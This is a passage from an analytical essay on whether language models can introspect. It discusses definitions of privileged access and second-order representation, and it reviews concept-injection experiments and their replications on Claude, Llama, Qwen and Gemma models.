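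This outsider is Ji-An and colleagues' ideal observer, which labelled sentences much more accurately than the language models did. So if a third party is allowed access to the weights, the reporting results fail the criterion, however the models arrived at their answers. If it isn't, it has to be another model or a text classifier, and the outcome again depends on which one the researchers pick.

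The comparison also depends on whether the computation for reading the text is counted. A model that has already read the text for some other purpose needs only one more token to give its report, or about $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ operations, while the outsider has to start from the beginning. If its earlier reading isn't counted, the model has a large advantage. Song and colleagues distinguish the computation a process requires from the extra resources used by inefficient hardware, but they don't settle whether the reading counts.

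They add a qualification that matters for probe directions. A very efficient shortcut to the value of a single neuron would intuitively not be introspection, plausibly because the state is too low-level, and their definition could exclude such states. This makes it hard to choose a direction to test. Morality is high-level enough to qualify, but it is easy to guess from the text. The 512th principal component avoids that problem, though it may be no more of a mental state than one neuron's value is. The best targets would be states that affect the model's behaviour and are hard to infer from the text. How firmly a model holds a belief is a reasonable candidate, so the belief-dominance experiment was worth trying even though much of the label turned out to be predictable from the names.

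Under Aoki and colleagues' definition of strict privileged access, the model only has to recover something that a reader of its input and output can't, however much computation the reader uses. Such a reader may be unable to recover labels from late principal components, but the models could barely report them either. The repeated-sentence tests were designed to hide the target, but the effects were too small and inconsistent to show that the models had access to it.

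### "Not recoverable from the text" depends on who is trying

Singh and colleagues state the requirement without mentioning a particular observer. The labels must depend on features of the activations that are not recoverable from the input alone. Read literally, no label computed from an unaltered model can meet this, because anyone with the weights and the probe direction can compute the label $y$ from the text $x$. The requirement only makes sense relative to a set $F$ of predictors that the observer could use. Write

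$$A_F = \max_{f \in F} P\big(f(x) = y\big)$$

for the best accuracy that any of them achieves. A model then has privileged access relative to $F$ if its own accuracy is higher than $A_F$.

If $F$ contains every possible function, it contains one that computes the model's activations exactly, so $A_F$ is 1 and no model has privileged access to anything. If $F$ contains only linear classifiers on averaged word embeddings, a model may exceed $A_F$ just by using word order. A useful $F$ lies between these extremes. It should contain predictors that interpret the text as well as the model does and have been given the same examples, but can't run the model.

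It is odd for a definition to imply that a company could take away a model's privileged access by publishing its weights, since this would change nothing in the model. Aoki and colleagues use hunger to explain the idea, and their example also shows the problem. If your doctor used a scanner to measure exactly how hungry you were, you would no longer know more about your hunger than anyone else, but you would still know it in the same way as before.

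It seems better to define introspection by how a model's internal state leads to its report, and to treat an advantage over outside readers as evidence of that process. If a model reports its states more accurately than every good reader of the text, it is probably using information the readers lack. If it only matches them, it may be reading the text as they do, or it may be consulting its activations and arriving at the same answers.

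### Using a state and representing it

Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection. When a model classifies a film review as positive, its answer depends on internal representations of sentiment, but no one concludes that it has introspected on them. They argue that giving a label doesn't count as introspection merely because researchers computed that label from the activations. They therefore add a second condition, second-order computation, which requires the model to represent its own representations as well as use them.

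They explain the difference by analogy to reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. Transformers always use their activations, and the question is whether they ever obtain descriptions of those activations and act on them too.

Accuracy can't settle whether a model is introspecting. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds some threshold. The rule could be very reliable, and the state would directly cause the report, but the rule only reacts to a number. Likewise, attention could carry a sentence's projection onto the probe direction to the label's position, where a later layer turns it into a 1. The model would give the same labels if it instead represented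 its moral reaction to the sentence as strong and chose the label on that basis.

They apply the same reasoning to Binder and colleagues' result. A model may predict its own behaviour by simulating it, as a person might imagine a situation and notice what they feel inclined to do. The outsider can't run that simulation, so the model has privileged access. But the simulation only reproduces the response, without representing anything about the states that produced it. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with this kind of simulation.

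*Introspection in LLMs* also requires that the second-order representation be closely connected to the state it describes, for example by being caused by it, and that the system construct it on the spot. Under this proposal, a person who explains their own behaviour using general knowledge about people, or who recalls a stored opinion about themselves, is not introspecting, even if they are right.

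#### The case for inferential self-knowledge

Some philosophers would reject the whole standard, and Singh and colleagues describe two such views. Carruthers holds that people know their own mental states through the same kind of inference they apply to other people's. Byrne holds that you find out whether you believe something by considering whether it is true. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your beliefs.

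Much human self-knowledge may rely on inference. Koriat found that people's apparent insight into their own memory can come from shallow cues such as familiarity. A definition that excludes all inference could exclude much of what people ordinarily call introspection, and it would be strange to hold language models to a standard that humans often fail to meet.

On Byrne's view, a model that labels sentences by moral tone has at least part of what it needs for introspection. It considers whether the act was kind, and the answer shows how it judges the act. But the activation label records a projection, so this procedure gives the wrong label whenever the projection doesn't match the judgement. Introspection also requires some conclusion of the form "I judge this to be kind", even on an inferential account. The model can do the task without reaching one, because it can learn that kind acts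 get a 1 and ignore the system message about the activation of its brain.

To test whether a model's success depends on treating the labels as facts about itself, researchers could tell it that the scores come from a different model's activations. If it labelled sentences just as accurately, its success would not depend on treating them that way.

Singh and colleagues accept that the inferential view is easier to satisfy, but say it isn't what motivates claims of introspective awareness in models. They seem right about what people hope for. The practical reason to want introspective models is that they could tell us things about themselves that we can't work out from the transcript, and a model that only makes inferences from the transcript doesn't do this.

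### Concept injection

In the experiments on labelled sentences, the text always determines the state. Lindsey added concept vectors to Claude models' activations, so the text alone no longer determined the state. He told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" and that some trials are controls, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. In one case, a vector for text in capital letters led Claude Opus 4.1 to report something related to loudness or shouting.

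Injection experiments largely avoid the observer problem. If the experimenters toss a coin to decide whether to inject a concept, an observer can't tell from the prompt whether they did, even with the model's weights and unlimited computing power. The model's reply could still contain clues, because the injection affects what the model writes. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept.

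Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. The production models gave no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same vectors did not make the models say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The kind of vector also mattered, since random vectors had an effect only at a much greater strength, and then in only 9 of 100 trials.

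Lindsey also considered whether the model says "yes" only because that lets it talk about the concept it is now inclined to mention. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept it liked if it had detected nothing. The success rate barely changed, at 18% over 50 trials.

#### A planted thought or a strange prompt?

Singh and colleagues point out that these trials can't distinguish a model that detects changes to its activations from one that detects anything unusual. They added a condition in which they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

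| Trial | Is something unusual? | Did anyone alter the activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | No | No |
| Concept injected | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt pushes a concept | Yes | No |

The answers in the two columns differ only in the last row. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the first two kinds of trial, with very few false reports, but often classified the obsession prompts as injections too. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer option for manipulation through the text. Llama performed near chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, which also reproduced most of the original pattern, failed as well.

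This is good evidence that these models do not recognise interventions on their activations as interventions. It is weaker evidence about second-order representation. A model that has just read that it is obsessed with oceans presumably does represent oceans strongly, so if it reports a planted thought, it is partly correct and wrong mainly about where the thought came from. Singh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a genuine monitor could represent its own state without knowing what caused that state, and that a model could identify the cause by a first-order shortcut. A model could also have answered the three-way question by rereading the obsession instruction in its prompt, so the failure is partly a failure to read the prompt correctly.

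Lindsey ran a related test on Claude models, injecting the concept "bread" while a model read an unrelated sentence. All the models could repeat the sentence and name the injected word well above chance, so they did not simply mistake the concept for part of the text. But Lindsey asked what word came to mind, and a model can answer that by saying whichever word is most available, as in the "love" example.

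#### Detecting that something happened, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent responses and named the right concept in 1.3% to 13.9%. For Llama, the ranges were 4.3% to 31.7% and 0.7% to 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in control trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

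Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. In general, the wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts and had no apparent connection to them in meaning. A model with a faint sense of the concept should have made near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

In a second test, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's earlier turn, "Ok.", with the concept itself, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. They conclude that the models detect an anomaly through an internal mechanism largely insensitive to content, and arrive at the concept some other way. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people notice that something is going on in their minds and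 then make up an explanation.

Their controls also show that the effect is fragile. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report that someone had injected a thought into another model as into itself. Even at one of the better settings, in 29% of trials it reported feeling as though it had hands. It reported thoughts injected into itself more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still believe the effect is real at those layers.

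A forum post, *Introspection or entropy?*, offers a simpler explanation, based on 14 open-weight models. Injection may just make a model less sure of whatever it would otherwise have answered. Take the difference $\Delta$ between the logits for "yes" and "no", and suppose injection raises it by 4 on every question. With

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

a question that starts at $\Delta = -10$, such as whether the Earth is flat, moves to −6, and "yes" still has a probability of only 0.2%. A question about injected thoughts that starts at −3 moves to +1, and "yes" goes from 5% to 73%. Counting how often the model says "yes" would make the injection appear to affect only the introspective question.

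The average shift in logits was almost exactly the same on the introspective question as on factual ones, although some models shifted much more on the introspective question and others much less. Across questions, injection tended to reduce confidence in both directions, so the models also became less sure that the Earth is round.

The same post tested whether detection is specific to a concept by asking about one concept while injecting either that concept or a very different one. No model shifted significantly more towards "yes" when the two matched. A member of Pearson-Vogel's team replied that the post's experiments keep the injection running while the model answers, whereas theirs switch it off first. In their experiments, the model's answers still carried up to 1.36 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected. So some information about the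 concept reaches later tokens through the stored keys and values. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may only make a word more probable, without the model recognising anything.

#### Mixed replications

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on the same model in which Lederman and Mahowald found detections. Both findings could be right, because prompt wording and injection strength strongly affect the results.

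Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reproduced a year of such experiments on a wide range of open-weight models and published the results on 4 December. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". Explanations without introspection can account for much of what looks like metacognitive access, and Shiller thinks this generally undermines the case for it. The most plausible candidates for such access are the leading companies' own models, which outsiders can't examine in this way. Shiller therefore puts the burden on researchers who can examine those models to show that they are different. This is reasonable, particularly since Lindsey's best results came from the most capable models in the original study.

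### Evidence that would favour a second-order mechanism

Researchers could combine activation labels with injection. While the model reads each example sentence, they would toss a coin to decide whether to add $+\delta w$ or $-\delta w$ to its activations, then stop the injection and show the result of the toss as the label. No observer could predict the label from the words. Both changes would be equally large, so detecting that something had disturbed the activations would not be enough to tell the labels apart. Researchers could also inject along a second direction, using a separate coin toss that is never shown as a label, to test whether the model can pick out the right quantity.

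Success would establish privileged access but would not rule out a first-order explanation. If $w$ is the morality direction, adding it may make the act in the sentence seem kinder to the model, which could then label sentences by how kind the acts seem.

To get further, researchers need to study the mechanism. Singh and colleagues recount that when behavioural evidence suggested animals monitor their own uncertainty, other researchers offered first-order explanations that didn't involve self-monitoring, and progress required neural evidence as well. Mechanisms are easier to study in language models, because researchers can record and change every internal quantity.

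In *Mechanisms of introspective awareness*, Macar and colleagues inject concepts into models including Gemma-3-27B, and count a model as introspectively aware only if it reports an injection more often when there is one than when there isn't. They identified a mechanism that reports anomalies. Such a mechanism might have nothing to do with a model's ordinary states, but *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* provides some evidence against this. In models trained to report low-level signals, the attention heads that report artificially introduced signals transfer moderately well to naturally occurring ones. An anomaly detector could still be a more complicated version of the threshold rule.

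One sign of a separate second-order process would be that researchers can damage it alone. If they disabled the components behind the reports, the model should still judge acts as kind or cruel as well as before, but should no longer be able to say how strongly it represents their kindness. Singh and colleagues regard this kind of dissociation as a practical signature of second-order representation, not part of its definition. The dissociation can't be sufficient to show a second-order process, since removing the threshold rule would also leave the rest of the model intact.

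One of Lindsey's results comes closer to ordinary self-monitoring. When experimenters put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then ask whether it intended the word, the model usually says it was an accident. If they also inject the word's concept into the model's activations from before the reply, the model more often says it intended the word. Injecting the concept during the later question has no similar effect. So the model seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own. But its answer may depend only on whether the word fits what came before, and the injection makes "bread" fit.

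A second-order representation should also be usable for more than one question. It should encode which state it is about and some property of that state, so that the model can compare two states, or report the strength of one while ignoring the other. Researchers could test this by planting two concepts at once, bread strongly and oceans weakly, and asking the model which is stronger. The threshold rule would no longer be a plausible explanation if they found components that encode the two strengths, and swapping those values made the model answer "oceans" while bread still had the greater influence on everything else it wrote.
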